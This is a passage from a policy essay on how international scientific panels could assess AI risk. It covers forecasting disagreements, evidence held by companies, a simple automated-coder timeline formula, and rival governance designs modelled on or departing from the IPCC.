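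Ireland's adviser used the right to record dissent in the interim International AI Safety Report of 2024 (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*). In a note, the adviser expressed concern that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". The note shows that one government's nominee disagreed, but a complaint about tone doesn't identify a finding that anyone could check.

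In one exercise, a group of worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They discussed their reasons at length, and neither group moved much towards the other. When the UN AI Panel released its first report, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Both groups could accept that statement, because even a 0.12% chance of catastrophe rules out a guarantee.

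Past accuracy doesn't settle the dispute. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with events. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

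The participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so it gives little reason to think the sceptics are also wrong about catastrophe. The participants weren't cautious about every technology either, since they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

### Evidence that ages quickly and belongs to companies

Research on AI may be out of date before it is finished, whereas an IPCC author can rely on a sea-level measurement from ten years ago. METR (2026) had been studying how much AI helps programmers by paying them $50 an hour to do tasks they chose, about half of them without AI. During 2025, more and more developers refused to take part on those terms. Among those who stayed, 30–50% held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study was therefore missing the people and tasks for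 which AI was probably most useful, and a longer, more careful trial would have the same problem.

An assessment can publish updates more often, as the International AI Safety Report does, but expert opinion may swing between editions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracked forecasts by well-known individuals. Only one of them moved their expected date for AGI earlier over 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, and called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". An assessment should at least show when each forecast was made and how it has changed.

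Much of the best evidence on AI also belongs to companies. Measurements of temperature and sea level are mostly public, whereas AI developers decide whether to release their test results and data on how people use their systems. Outside forecasters have to rely on the data they can get, and this can shift the dates they predict by years.

Kokotajlo's simplest forecast of an automated coder shows how. He starts from the speed-up that AI now gives software engineers, where 2 means that they work twice as fast. He assumes that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The waiting time in months is then:

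5 × log₂(19 ÷ (present speed-up − 1))

Estimates of the present speed-up differ widely:

| Present speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Months until an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's study | 44 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's study | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's own median | 21 |
| 4 | A survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 13 |

The first and last rows use the same formula but are more than two and a half years apart. METR thinks the missing developers and tasks make its figures too low. Anthropic's staff have seen the newest systems, but the AI Futures Project suspects they overestimate how much AI helps them. Only Anthropic could run the test that would show who is closer to the truth.

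Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could collect companies' data, anonymise it and pass it to scientists. Few organisations could do this yet. The UN panel's report describes the institutions needed for independent assessments as "embryonic", according to *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* in The Indian Express.

### Few past forecasts to learn from

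Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts who have judged known quantities well, would be hard to apply to AI risk. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, only 38 have answers so far, and the next group won't have them until 2030. Even with more answers, the weights might not help, because no link has been found between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives a possible reason, which is that skill at predicting near-term events may not carry over to something radically new.

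Ice-sheet experts have the same difficulty, because nobody has observed a large ice sheet collapse. But climate scientists can check their models against half a century of warming, while nearly all the most important questions for an AI assessment resemble the ice-sheet problem. The samples are also small. The pilot study that supplied the International AI Safety Report's figures on accelerating progress surveyed 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, according to METR (2025).

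Waiting may not narrow the disagreement much either. The worried and sceptical groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their estimates of the risk of catastrophe closer together. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 20.

The tournament does support two simpler practices, taking the median of many forecasts and extending the current trend. The median was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, and the extended trend also beat most individuals. An AI assessment could therefore print the unweighted median beside the extended trend, along with the individual answers. Readers would see when experts expected a break in the trend, and the assessors could ask those experts why.

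### Two reports instead of one

The main attraction of the IPCC's procedure is that governments can't easily disown what they have approved. Since 2024, several proposals have aimed to secure some of that commitment from governments for AI assessments without letting delegates weaken the text.

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, written after a workshop in July 2024, Pouget and colleagues doubted that a single body could be fast, rigorous and politically accepted, so they proposed two reports. The UN would write one with its member states, much as the IPCC does. This report would cover a broad range of AI's risks and benefits and follow a cycle of several years. Independent academics would write the other at least once a year and cover only the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse its questions but would not help draft it.

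The paper proposes putting forecasts and scenarios in the academics' report, because governments could easily politicise them. It rejects the IPCC's approach on this point, noting that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions to reach political compromise.

Under the plan, governments would commit only to findings whose wording they controlled. They would be committed to the UN report they had negotiated, but not to the academics' report on the most serious dangers, unless delegates allowed its findings into the UN report. A cycle of several years would also be too slow to keep up with much of the evidence on AI.

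Another weakness of line-by-line approval for AI assessments is that a few governments with AI industries of their own would probably do most of the negotiating. Most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*.

### Two-thirds votes and footnotes

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes an annual report meant to have both scientific independence and political support. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would draft the report and include "all credible positions" on each issue. A council of 40 member states would then decide whether to approve it.

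The white paper keeps the IPCC's idea that governments should endorse the text, but does not require consensus, because a yearly report leaves little time for it. The council would try to reach consensus but could approve the report by a two-thirds vote. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 states, voted to change it. Any council member could add a dissenting footnote.

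This rule would have protected the income figures in Berlin unless two-thirds of the governments had voted to remove them.

The experts would still be exposed to pressure. Since the whole report needs 27 votes, any 14 states could reject it, and they could use that threat to win changes they could never pass as amendments. A majority of 27 could also overrule the experts on a finding, whereas IPCC authors can usually stop wording that contradicts their chapters. Governments would also be less committed to the findings than under the IPCC's process. A government that had lost a vote, added a footnote or had no seat on the council could disown a finding more easily than one that had accepted it in an approval session.

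### Independent experts and no government vote

The UN adopted neither plan and gave governments no vote on its panel's text. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the UN University, defends the choice of an independent panel. Velasco heads AI policy at the UN's digital office, so the brief is an insider's view.

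It credits line-by-line approval with winning political support from the IPCC's member governments, but argues that the process is slow and brings political negotiation into scientific summaries. It adopts the IPCC's practice of assessing evidence without prescribing policy, but proposes annual reports instead of the IPCC's long cycle. It also recommends that panels use companies' knowledge while guarding against conflicts of interest.

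One of its models is the UN's committee on atomic radiation, which has assessed evidence since 1955 and leaves safety standards to other bodies. Governments review the committee's drafts but don't approve them, and the General Assembly acknowledges the reports in a resolution. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee has only 31 member countries.

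Under the UN's design, governments commit themselves to the panel's existence and mandate, not to its findings. The danger is that governments will reject the findings. In one of the brief's own examples, the United States, Canada and Australia rejected an international assessment of agricultural science that more than 400 experts had worked on between 2005 and 2008. The brief also acknowledges that scientists have no consensus yet on what AI is or what impact it can have. That is a good reason to publish rival views, but the brief's main recommendations don't cover how to do so.

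In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke looks at what the panel lost by leaving governments out. Oweke had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Those countries wanted a loose channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a bigger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

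At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments sets the rules for conflicts of interest, review and approval. The AI panel's founding resolution was vague, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs had to write such rules themselves. Oweke thinks the panel can still earn legitimacy if it is open about its procedures, demonstrably independent and willing to represent diverse perspectives. He doubts it can be fully independent of industry, because four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies.

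Good procedure would make the panel's reports harder to dismiss, but it wouldn't commit any government to them. Governments might feel more bound by the reports if they had agreed on the rules. But the dispute over AR7's timetable shows that governments that control procedure can delay a report without changing its text.

None of these designs commits governments to the findings as firmly as an IPCC approval session does without giving them some control over the text. The Oxford plan comes closest, and the UN could adopt its footnotes but leave out the council's power to amend or reject. Each government would have a few weeks to state which findings it disputed and why, and the panel would print the replies. A government that doubted a finding would have to object in public, as Saudi Arabia did in Madrid, or let it stand, but its objection could not remove the finding. Silence would commit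 a government less than a vote would, since its officials might not have read the report.
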